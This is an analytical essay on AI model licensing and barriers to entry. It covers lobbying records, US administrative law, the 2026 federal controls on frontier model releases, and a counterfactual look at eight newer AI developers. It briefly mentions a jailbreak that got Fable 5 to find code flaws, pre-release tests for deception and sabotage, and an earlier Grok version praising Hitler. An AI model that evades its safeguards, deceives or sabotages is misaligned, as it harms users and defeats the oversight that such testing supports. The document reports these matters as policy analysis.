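Motives are hard to observe, but the charge that a company wants licensing in order to exclude rivals leads to some predictions. Such a company would be expected to ask for conditions that it already meets and newcomers do not, oppose exemptions for small companies, and want licensing more as its competitors get stronger. Internal documents that discussed licensing as a barrier to entry would be better evidence, but Sacks's 2025 post cited none.

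OpenAI's record mostly contradicts these predictions. A month after Altman asked the Senate to require licenses, Time magazine reported that the company had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to test them and take precautions against catastrophes. By May 2025, when OpenAI faced stronger competition, Altman had turned against licensing. The company seems to support regulation in general but resist binding rules when they are close to being adopted.

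This pattern better fits the opposite accusation, made in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), that companies promote safety technologies partly to steer governments toward voluntary standards and self-governance. If a company succeeded, both it and its rivals would avoid a license and its costs.

Anthropic's record is harder to interpret. In 2024 it asked California's legislators to remove a planned new agency from SB 1047 and to limit the state's power to act before a model had caused harm. A company hoping to capture an agency would not normally try to prevent its creation. Anthropic later supported a law with a high revenue threshold, and then supported a lower computing threshold that would cover more of its own models. These positions spare small companies and add to Anthropic's own duties.

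The timing is less favorable to Anthropic, which asked for less regulation in 2024, when it was smaller and usually behind OpenAI, and for more in 2026, when it had taken the lead. Models also became much more dangerous in those two years, especially in their ability to hack, so a sincere company might have changed its position in the same way. The details of the wait between models that Amodei proposed would be more revealing, because it could mainly slow either the leaders or the companies catching up, depending on how Congress wrote it.

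Marcus, who has criticized Altman for years, told the senators that sitting beside Altman had convinced him that Altman was sincere about the risks. But a license proposed in good faith can raise rivals' costs as much as one proposed cynically. The lobbying record gives little support to the claim that companies seek licenses mainly to exclude competitors, but it doesn't show how they would behave once they had to deal with a licensing agency.

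### Limits on a licensing agency under US law

Under American law an agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. Mark and Scher, who consider approval regulation a sound policy, conclude that no existing agency has the authority to license frontier models. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of their own statutes. These rulings would make it hard for an AI agency to require licenses from companies that Congress had not meant to cover. But Congress could still give the agency wide discretion if it did so clearly.

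Courts overturn agency decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious", including those that rely on factors Congress did not want the agency to consider, ignore an important part of the problem or contradict the agency's own evidence. A newcomer could win by showing that officials had applied a stricter test to it than to OpenAI, but this would be hard to show if the standards were secret, as they are under the administration's 2026 testing framework. Even if it won, the court would usually tell the agency to decide again instead of granting the license, and by then the model would probably be out of date.

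A company singled out for worse treatment could also invoke the constitutional right to equal protection. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court let a homeowner sue a village that had demanded a 33-foot strip of her land before connecting her to the water supply, when it asked her neighbors for 15 feet. Mark and Scher think an AI developer would be very unlikely to win such a claim, because the agency would need only a rational reason for treating it differently.

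Slow rulemaking is another problem. The White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule, the public then gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the final review can take another 90. Together these steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. An agency that wants to collect the same information from ten or more companies or people must follow a separate procedure, and the steps Mark and Scher list for it add up to 268 days. New safety tests could therefore be a model generation out of date by the time developers have to pass them.

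Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from most of these steps. The exemption would keep the tests current, but the comment period lets a startup or an independent scientist object to a test that suits only the leading companies. Officials in a hurry would probably consult the developers they already knew. The agency could reduce this risk by putting a new test into force at once, taking comments afterward and then having to revise or defend it.

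Due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure, would protect existing license holders better than new applicants. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a person can demand a hearing only over something he is already entitled to. A license holder usually has such an entitlement. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Court required Georgia to give an uninsured driver a hearing before suspending his license after an accident. OpenAI could expect a hearing before it lost a license, except in an emergency. A first-time applicant might have no right to a hearing. Mark and Scher doubt that courts would recognize a developer's interest in a model that does not exist yet. They suggest licenses that expire unless renewed, which would require established companies to qualify again.

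Congress could help newcomers by writing into the statute that the agency "shall issue" a license to every qualified applicant, as some gun laws do. A frontier developer that met the conditions would then have a legal right to a license, which it could defend in court. This would help only if Congress or the agency made the conditions specific enough for a judge to tell whether the developer had met them.

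## Federal control of model releases in 2026

Congress has passed no licensing law for AI, "shall issue" or otherwise. But in 2026 the Trump administration decided when customers could use several frontier models, without publishing standards for those decisions. This is the closest the United States has come to testing discretionary approval, though it has lasted only six months.

### Executive Order 14409

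In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had advanced hacking abilities. President Trump responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs officials to assess models' cyber capabilities with classified tests. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models."

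Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered and give the government access for up to 30 days. It could then work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who would get the model early.

The order explicitly states that this does not authorize any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for AI models. It also creates no right enforceable in court, so a startup could not sue under it to demand a review or to complain that officials had treated OpenAI better.

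The 30 days end when the developer gives the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, an essay written before the events of mid-June, points out that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long the partners can have a model to themselves. A developer could therefore wait much longer than 30 days to sell to ordinary customers. According to press reports cited in the essay, the administration originally planned a 90-day period and shortened it because the industry was skeptical.

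### The export controls on Anthropic

On June 12, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to switch both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. Presumably it could not quickly check the nationality of the hundreds of millions of people it said were using one of the models. Its other models stayed on sale.

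A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, described the order as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

Officials gave no specific reason in their letter. Anthropic understood that they had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, which consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The company replied that the technique had found only minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It argued that if officials withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak, no frontier developer could release a new model.

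Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and outsiders can't check its account against the government's evidence. Smith, Microsoft's president, thought officials had been right to act on what they knew. But according to Anthropic, the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Cooperating with officials before release evidently did not guarantee that they would leave the model on the market.

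Anthropic restored access on July 1, after 19 days.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. Instead, it gave the model to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested the limited release. Altman called this "bad news" in a post that the Center for American Progress quotes. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

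For those 12 days, no known legal order prevented OpenAI from releasing the model to everyone. But two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had shown that it could take a model off the market in an evening, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, wrote that the big question after June 12 had been whether the administration was singling out Anthropic or making policy for the whole industry. He took the request to OpenAI to mean that the policy was industry-wide. However, Anthropic received a binding order about models already on sale, while OpenAI received a request about a model it had not yet launched.

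### The unpublished framework

By early July, officials were negotiating voluntary release standards with AI companies, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). At the end of the month it was still unclear how the reviews would work, which models they would cover and whether they were truly voluntary (Hess, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, 2026).

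The administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline. It then refused to say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. On August 4, officials presented the framework to executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to take part.

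Most of what is publicly known about the rulebook's contents comes from unnamed people. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that it covers closed, state-of-the-art models that pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined either "state of the art" or "national security risk". Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials from several parts of the administration will review it. During the review, the company has to keep the model in a high-security environment and limit its employees' access.

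Twenty-eight organizations, ranging from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework. In their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that officials might have to withhold some parts for security reasons, but wanted to see the standards and procedures. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents on the framework and reached an agreement with the government in September, but in early November the White House declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

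### The Joint Commitment

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on September 29, after a meeting with Trump. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, keep the models from hacking into other systems, and submit to independent audits. A committee of each company's board would review progress reports. Trump called the document "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no means of enforcing it.

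Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the commitment's terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. A company that does not sign faces no known penalty, so the commitment cannot legally keep anyone out of the market. It could still affect a newcomer if large customers bought only from signatories. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start, which leaves room for stricter terms later.

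### Whether this amounts to licensing

Critics with different politics use nearly the same phrase for what the administration has done. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in his article for the center that the administration's steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did, because the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He used the same label in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), which Lawfare published in October.

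Dean Ball, who had worked in Trump's White House science office, argued when Trump signed the order that its voluntary program would really be involuntary licensing. On June 26 he considered himself proved right. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), on the Foundation for American Innovation's website, he complained that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Nolan that the administration seemed likely to produce something more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy.

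Ball has a stake in the issue because of his move to OpenAI, whose model the government had held back. He discussed the move in Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, where he also criticized officials for imposing the June controls with "about 90 minutes' notice". But Conner and Thierer, neither of whom works for a developer, share his complaint about unclear rules.

The administration rejects the term "licensing". At the September meeting, the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also found that the order stopped "short of formal licensing", and warned that dangerous models could escape review if major developers declined to take part.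 Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the September document a step toward self-regulation and mostly welcomed it.

Much of this disagreement arises because the writers are describing different documents or actions. The Congressional Research Service described the text of the order, Londono described the companies' promises, and Conner and Ball described what officials did in June. Companies could ignore the order without violating it, but the directive to Anthropic was mandatory.

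For 19 days Anthropic needed a license in the strict sense, because it could not lawfully let foreign nationals use its two best models without the government's agreement. OpenAI faced no such prohibition, and no known rule requires every developer to get permission before a release. In practice the system is closest to the Romney group's 2024 bill. That bill included grounds for refusal, time limits and an appeal process, but the administration has published no equivalent.

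### Effect on the number of frontier developers

The June restrictions did not remove any developer from the frontier. On September 1, the two affected companies still ranked first and second on Epoch AI's scale. Anthropic led with Fable 5, one of the models the government had taken off the market. At the recent rate of progress, scores on the scale rise by about 0.7 points in 19 days and about 0.5 points in 12 days.

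A much longer suspension would have had little effect on the number of frontier developers. If Anthropic had been unable to sell Fable 5 until after September 1, OpenAI would have led with 161.7 points. The other six frontier developers would have been three weeks closer to the lead, and Z.ai, more than eight months behind, would still have been too far back to count as one. Anthropic would have remained a frontier developer if its next-best public model scored about 153.5 or more.

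The controls applied first to the leading developers because officials were worried about the most capable models. In the short run, that helps companies trying to catch up. It also helps Chinese developers, since the federal government has no comparable power to delay a release in China. Some people told Nolan that exempting open-weight models would have the same effect, because followers that publish their weights would face fewer obstacles.

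These controls did not stop anyone from training a model, but they could slow development. The directive barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the two models, and the framework reportedly limits employees' access during a review. A laboratory that uses its best model to help build the next one would lose some of that help, and a company with many foreign researchers would lose the most.

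Ball was more concerned about revenue. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he argued that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors match it, so every week of delay matters. The earlier calculations on waiting support his argument. If a model sells for 180 days, a 19-day interruption would eliminate about a tenth of its revenue. Anthropic could absorb that loss, but a newcomer would find it harder, especially if only trusted partners could use the model for a period after the government's review.

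He also said that nobody builds $100 billion data centers to serve about a hundred approved customers. In the free-entry model, limiting who can buy an AI model reduces market size, S, without changing the fixed cost of entry, F. If a permanent restriction halved S in the large market from the earlier example, only three of its five companies could cover their costs. An export ban might come close to halving the market for a developer with half its sales abroad. So far the restrictions have been too short to test this, and developers have kept building.

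Six months is also too short to measure deterrence. A company that gave up plans for a frontier model in July would not have had one to release by December even if it had continued, and investors rarely announce which companies they decided not to fund. Investors were still interested in AI laboratories in the week of the August meeting, when Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and three colleagues raised money for a new company, Discovery Loop. However, Discovery Loop plans to use AI to automate scientific research and may never train a frontier model.

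### Evidence from smaller developers

If the framework applies only to state-of-the-art models, as reported, it probably does not cover a company that is still catching up. As with Altman's exemption for small companies, the company would become subject to review just as it began to compete with the leaders. It would then need to know the rules, which small companies have had less opportunity to learn. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that officials had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from the discussions.

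The table shows how close eight American companies were to the lead on September 1 and whether they took part in the administration's arrangements. The meeting column uses partial lists from Nolan and from SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026), so a company marked "not named" may have attended.

| Company | Months behind the leader | August 4 meeting | Joint Commitment |
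|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0 | Attended | Signed |
| OpenAI | 0.7 | Attended | Signed |
| Google | 4.6 | Attended | Signed |
| xAI | 5.4 | Not named | Signed |
| Meta | 6.3 | Attended | Signed |
| Thinking Machines | 10.6 | Not named | Not a signatory |
| Nvidia | More than 16 | Attended | Signed |
| Amazon | Nearly 36 | Not named | Not a signatory |

All five American frontier developers signed the Joint Commitment, including Meta and xAI, which were well behind the leaders, so officials did not deal only with the two or three strongest companies. Model quality was not their only criterion, though. Nvidia attended the meeting and signed, even though it was further behind than Thinking Machines, a startup. Nobody has established whether Thinking Machines wanted to take part or could have obtained the framework by asking.

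The coalition argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench their models and lead to regulatory capture. Entrenchment is plausible even if officials approve every model they review. A company that knows the tests can prepare for them while training a model, while others may discover a problem only when they have finished the model and are running out of money.

Some companies that publish their models' weights told Nolan that they did not know whether they could submit a model for government review. If they can't, cautious customers may prefer reviewed closed models.

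These losses are so far feared but not documented. Apart from the leaders, Nolan names no company that the government delayed or refused, and quotes no small laboratory by name. No AI developer signed the coalition's letter. Neither the letter nor Nolan's article describes how companies such as Cohere, a Canadian developer, or Amazon have dealt with the framework. This lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody was harmed, because a startup waiting for approval would have good reason to keep quiet to avoid annoying the officials reviewing its model or alarming its investors.

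Amazon's Ergo is the only addition to the count since the framework took shape, but it probably fell outside the framework because it is an open-weight model. It is still unknown how a newcomer with a closed, state-of-the-art model would fare.

### What could replace discretionary approval

Ball's complaints imply that any replacement should at least have clear requirements and quick decisions. A year earlier, before he joined the White House, he co-wrote *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment proposal to regulate large developers instead of particular models. The proposal predates the 2026 controls, so it was not meant to replace them, but it would treat a new entrant very differently.

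The unpublished framework reportedly applies to any closed model that is powerful and dangerous enough, even a company's first. A rule based on company size would instead exempt a new developer until it became large. That exemption might help less if size were measured by spending rather than revenue, because a new developer could spend enough to be covered before it had sold anything.

Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, but the government would have to disclose the decision, the company could challenge it in court, and Congress could overrule it. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it follows a transparent process set out in law. Neither approach would require a new entrant to apply for permission in advance. If its model were restricted, however, the entrant would need a hearing within days, because a company with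 one model and no other income could run out of money before it won an ordinary lawsuit.

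## Which entrants of 2023 to 2025 a license would have stopped

The controls of 2026 came too late to affect the companies that entered frontier AI between 2023 and 2025. If Congress had turned the Blumenthal–Hawley framework of September 2023 into a law that took effect in January 2024, those companies would have needed licenses. What each company had done by the time it needed one gives a rough idea of how its application would have gone.

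The framework left many details open, so the test needs some assumptions. We assume that a company needs a license once it starts training a model about as capable as the original GPT-4, the example in the text from Senator Blumenthal's office. We also assume that the law covers companies based in the United States and foreign ones that sell through an American company, that an applicant has to show it runs the framework's four programs, and that the oversight body is ready on the first day and answers within 90 days. The last assumption is generous, because writing the rules could have taken most of 2024.

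The eight entrants are xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Amazon's Nova team, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Thinking Machines and Reflection AI. Three of them (xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot) were frontier developers in September 2026, and Amazon arguably became one in December.

### Money and computing power

| Company | Start | Money before its first large model | When it matched GPT-4's computing power | Home |
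|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | March 2023 | About $135 million | August 2024, with Grok-2 | US |
| Moonshot | March 2023 | Reportedly about 2 billion yuan ($275 million) | Not by mid-2025 | China |
| Mistral | April 2023 | About €490 million | July 2024, with Mistral Large 2 | France |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | Its parent hedge fund's money | Not by mid-2025 | China |
| Amazon's Nova team | 2023 | Amazon's own money | Unknown | US |
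| Reflection AI | March 2024 | At least $2.1 billion | Possibly October 2026, with Beam | US |
| SSI | June 2024 | About $8 billion, with no model yet | Unknown | US and Israel |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | At least $2 billion | Not with its first model | US |

A license costing $100 million a year would have taken three quarters of the money xAI reported raising in a securities filing in December 2023, a month after it released Grok-1. But Grok-1 was weaker than GPT-4 and would not have needed a license, and xAI raised another $6 billion in May 2024, three months before it released Grok-2. The license would have been a heavier burden for Mistral, taking about a fifth of everything it had raised by February 2024, when it released Mistral Large.

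The startups founded later had far more money before they had a model. Reflection AI, started by two former Google DeepMind researchers, had $130 million in March 2025 and raised $2 billion that October, according to SiliconANGLE's *Reflection AI lands $2B at $8B valuation to expand frontier AI infrastructure* (2025). It released its first model a year later. By then it had also signed agreements for computing power worth $7.3 billion, according to Forlini's *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (2026). Thinking Machines, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, was founded in February 2025, according to Contrary Research. It raised $2 billion within five months and was reportedly seeking another $5 billion by November, according to Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*. For companies this rich, the risk of being refused a license would have mattered much more than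 its expense.

Several entrants matched GPT-4's abilities with less computing power. A common rule of thumb estimates the first stage of training at six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. Inkling, the first model from Thinking Machines, uses 41 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, according to *Inkling* (Willison, 2026). That gives about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly half of GPT-4's.

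It is harder to tell whether Reflection's Beam took as much computing power to train as GPT-4. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters at a time, according to Turing Post, so to equal GPT-4 in the first stage of training alone it would have needed about 150 trillion tokens, more than three times as many as Inkling. That seems unlikely, but Reflection also put a lot of computing power into reinforcement learning. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* that the whole run took several thousand high-end chips two months. If there were 5,000 chips, each would have had to average about 8 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second to match GPT-4, a rate the newest chips can reach.

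xAI is therefore the only one of the five American entrants that a law using GPT-4's computing power as its threshold would definitely have covered. A capability threshold would also have covered Thinking Machines and Reflection, and almost certainly Amazon, which compared Nova Pro with the much newer GPT-4o at its launch in December 2024. The Center for AI Policy suggested in 2023 requiring a license for any system that passed at least one of several thresholds, which would have had the same effect as the capability threshold assumed here.

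### What xAI could have shown

xAI is the most important case, because it is the only American startup of the eight that had reached the frontier by September 2026. It would have had to apply before training Grok-2, in the first half of 2024. At that time it had no published risk management framework. In May 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, which asked companies to publish a framework by the next summit, in February 2025. xAI published a draft that month and the final version in August 2025.

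The nine months between xAI's promise and its draft were probably due more to the deadline than to the amount of work. Amazon signed the same commitments and also published its framework in February 2025. xAI would presumably have finished sooner if it had been unable to sell a model without a framework. If it had kept to its actual schedule, which is the slow case, Grok-2 would have come out about six months late.

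The delay would have been more expensive if xAI could not train models while it waited for a license. Its Memphis data center, with 100,000 chips, began operating in the summer of 2024. Without a license, the company could have rented out the chips or used them for smaller models, but it could not have trained Grok-3 there in time to release it in February 2025.

xAI's record looks weakest on pre-release testing. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a system card, the report on abilities, limits and dangers that leading developers usually publish with a new model. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless" (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

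If Hendrycks was right, xAI had a testing program and might have met the condition as the senators wrote it, because a private report to the oversight body would have been enough. xAI published a card for Grok 4 on August 20, six weeks after the release. Delaying the release until then would have set the company back about one and a half points on Epoch AI's scale at the recent rate of progress, too little to remove it from the frontier. Nolan also points out that Google and OpenAI had released models before their system cards, so an agency that insisted on a finished report would have delayed established companies as well.

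xAI did investigate incidents, though in its own way. That July an earlier version of Grok praised Hitler in public. xAI apologized, traced similar behavior in Grok 4 partly to web searches that the model made about itself, changed its instructions and published the changes. An agency would have wanted such reports sent to it, which is a small step for a company already writing them. Data governance could have caused more trouble. In August 2024, the month of Grok-2's release, Ireland's data regulator took the social network X to court over the use of Europeans' posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop.

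Based on this record, xAI would probably have received a license late. An agency could have refused the company a license for a time, but the framework gave no grounds for refusing one once the company had set up the four programs.

### The other seven

Few companies had a written policy on frontier risks in January 2024. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company adopted it that September, the same month as the senators' framework. METR later counted twelve developers with published policies. Its list includes Amazon and xAI but not Mistral, DeepSeek or Moonshot.

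Amazon would have had little difficulty getting a license. It had promised the White House in July 2023 to test its models before release, and it had a large security staff and long experience with regulators. It published its safety framework two months after releasing the first Nova models, so an agency might have asked for the framework earlier. Amazon could have tolerated a delay because it already sold access to other companies' models, including Anthropic's.

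Mistral had shown less interest in safety work. It released its first model in September 2023 by posting a download link, and warned that the chat version had no moderation mechanism. It signed the Seoul commitments but did not publish a frontier policy when the others did in February 2025. As a French company, it could have ignored the license at home. But it sold Mistral Large through Microsoft from the first day, so on the assumption made here it would have needed one. It would probably have had to write its safety programs first, which would have delayed its American sales but not its European business.

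DeepSeek and Moonshot trained their models in China and had no comparable American sales partner. They had to satisfy Chinese officials before offering chatbots to the public there. In its January 2025 paper on its R1 model, DeepSeek reported no tests for help with weapons or hacking. It added a safety assessment to a later version, published in *Nature* that September. If Congress had extended the license requirement to every service that Americans could use, regulators might have refused to license DeepSeek's app, which topped the American download charts in January 2025. DeepSeek would then have lost American users but kept its funding, which came from a Chinese hedge fund.

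It is almost impossible to judge whether a license would have stopped SSI. Ilya Sutskever founded it with two colleagues in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. They wanted to protect its safety work from short-term commercial pressure, according to ABC News' *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"*. FutureSearch (2026) found that SSI had released no model, product or paper as of November 14, 2026. Without customers, it has no releases to test and few incidents to report. It would still need a license to train a model like GPT-4, but nobody outside the company knows whether it has trained one. It may soon do so, if it has not already, because Nvidia's investment in July 2026 will let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026).

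Thinking Machines would have applied for a license with better evidence than xAI had in 2024. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that the company tested the model before release for deception, sabotage, and willingness or ability to help with weapons and cyberattacks. Some tests used versions trained not to refuse, to estimate what a person could get from Inkling after removing its safeguards. The company concluded that Inkling added no material risk beyond open-weight models already available. Willison found the card much shorter than he expects from American laboratories, so a licensing agency would probably have asked for details. The card covers testing and data but describes no program for reporting incidents.

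Reflection had published an Open Safety Framework and a Beam Safety Technical Report. Reflection AI's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff* names them as the basis of the company's approach. Deutscher reported that the company also gave users tools to measure how their own changes affect Beam's safeguards. These are signs of a risk management and testing program, but they do not establish how good it is.

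### Sorting the eight companies

| Company | Likely outcome | Main reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Not covered | Trained in China, without an American sales partner | Medium |
| Moonshot | Not covered | Same as DeepSeek | Medium |
| SSI | Not covered so far | No known model at GPT-4's level | Low |
| Amazon's Nova team | Covered and likely licensed | Staff, money and earlier testing promises | High |
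| Thinking Machines | Covered and likely licensed | Tested for dangerous abilities before release | Medium |
| Reflection AI | Covered and likely licensed | Had a safety framework and a report on Beam | Low |
| xAI | Covered and delayed | No written framework when it trained Grok-2 | Medium |
| Mistral | Covered for American sales and delayed | No published frontier policy | Low |

No company falls into the remaining category, covered and likely refused, because each could have set up whatever programs it lacked. A six-month delay would have mattered for xAI in 2024 and early 2025, but it would not necessarily have left the company behind in September 2026. All eight of that month's frontier developers could still have been at the frontier under licensing.

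The result depends on how the agency interprets its powers. A lax agency might accept any plausible written description of the four programs. A strict one might demand complete test results, security at the third of RAND's five levels and a good safety record before granting a license. A third might keep the original conditions but also require developers to be able to monitor and withdraw a model, which would exclude open weights.

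| Company | Lax license | Strict license | No open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Licensed | Refused at first | Delayed; closed models only |
| Mistral | Licensed | Refused at first | Delayed; closed models only |
| Amazon | Licensed | Licensed, perhaps late | Nova licensed, Ergo refused |
| Thinking Machines | Licensed | Delayed | Refused for Inkling as released |
| Reflection AI | Licensed | Delayed | Refused for Beam as released |
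| SSI | Not covered so far | Not covered so far | Not covered so far |
| DeepSeek and Moonshot | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

A lax license would have meant some paperwork and a wait. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers below the frontier, shows how little an applicant might have needed. It starts with cheap preliminary tests and adds stricter measures only when a model shows more dangerous abilities. A startup could have copied the template and changed the details.

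The strict license might have eliminated one frontier developer, xAI. By August 2025 xAI had a final framework, a system card and, by its own account, roughly the required security, so a strict agency that rejected it in early 2024 might have accepted it a year and a half later. But the company might not have survived the wait. It raised $6 billion in May 2024, and investors might have refused to put in so much while it could not lawfully train its next model. Its founder, Elon Musk, could have paid for some of the delay himself, which makes xAI's survival more likely than that of a startup without a very rich owner, but still uncertain.

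Even permanently refusing Mistral a license would not have changed the September 2026 count, because its best model was more than sixteen months behind the leader. A refusal would still have left American customers with one fewer supplier.

An agency that banned open weights would have hurt the newest American startups most. Thinking Machines could have kept Inkling on its own computers and sold access through Tinker, its service for adapting models. Reflection's whole plan depends on letting others download its models, though it might have survived by supplying the federal agencies with which it has agreements. Neither company was within seven months of the lead. Forlini reported that Beam performed about as well as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in Reflection's own tests, and GLM-5.2 was nine months behind in September. The September count would have stayed at eight unless the rule had also driven out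 an older company such as Meta. Amazon would have been missing from the December count unless it had offered Ergo only as a closed service.

A ban on open weights could have more effect later. According to FutureSearch, Reflection plans a larger model for early 2027. If that model reached the frontier, a rule that had stopped Beam would have prevented a new frontier developer, and the loss would not have appeared in the 2026 count.

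### Companies that left without a license

Three well-funded American startups gave up training ever larger models in 2024, when no license was required. Inflection, founded in 2022, had raised about $1.5 billion, more than ten times as much as xAI reported in December 2023. According to Epoch AI's list, Inflection said it trained its last model, Inflection-2.5, with 40% of the computing power used for GPT-4. Twelve days after announcing the model in March 2024, Inflection lost two of its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft, which reportedly paid the company about $650 million, mainly for the right to use its models. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had about a million daily users, but the company had not found a way to make enough money from them. It turned to selling AI services to businesses.

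Adept, which had raised about $415 million, wanted to build AI that could operate software for office workers. In June 2024 Amazon hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, and much of his team. Adept said it would concentrate on its product because training its own general models would have required devoting much of its attention to raising money. Luan then led an Amazon laboratory that worked on agents in the Nova family, so Adept's exit strengthened Amazon, one of the eight entrants.

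Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, lost its founders to Google in August 2024. Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that included the right to use Character.AI's technology. The startup had millions of users and had raised about $190 million. It said many more trained models had become available since it started, and it would make more use of other companies' models.

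All three faced the problem described in the entry model. Their next AI system would have cost much more than the last, and their revenue could not cover it. The companies that hired their founders could pay for AI research from their other businesses. Regulation may have affected the form of these deals, because hiring the staff and licensing the technology draws less attention from competition authorities than buying a company. There is no sign that safety rules drove anyone out. Inflection had made the same promises to the White House as Amazon and would probably have met the framework's conditions.

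None of the three was a frontier developer by the seven-month standard when it left. Inflection reported that its last model came close to GPT-4, which was then a year old, and neither Adept nor Character.AI had published a model that good. A license costing $100 million a year would have used up Character.AI's funding in under two years. For Inflection, the fee would have been a small part of the money it needed to compete with OpenAI, and could have brought forward its decision to leave by a few months at most.

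### What the exercise cannot settle

Judging a company by what it did without a license probably overstates the chance that it would have been refused one. xAI published no system card with Grok 4 because no law required one. By April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) was reporting test results on weapons, hacking and manipulation. California's disclosure law had taken effect that January, although xAI had begun publishing such cards earlier. Thinking Machines Lab adapted even faster to a European rule, publishing its *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026) and naming a representative in the European Union on the day it released Inkling. Both examples concern disclosure, which is much easier to provide than strong security or proof that a model is safe.

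The exercise may also overestimate the later startups' chances of getting a license. Thinking Machines and Reflection tested their models in 2026, when established methods and experienced people were available. A license in 2024 would have required similar work when there were fewer specialists to hire. On the other hand, the founders of all three later American startups had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They would have known more about safety testing than the average applicant, and an agency that valued reputation would have recognized them. A license might therefore have favored people leaving the established laboratories over equally able people from elsewhere.

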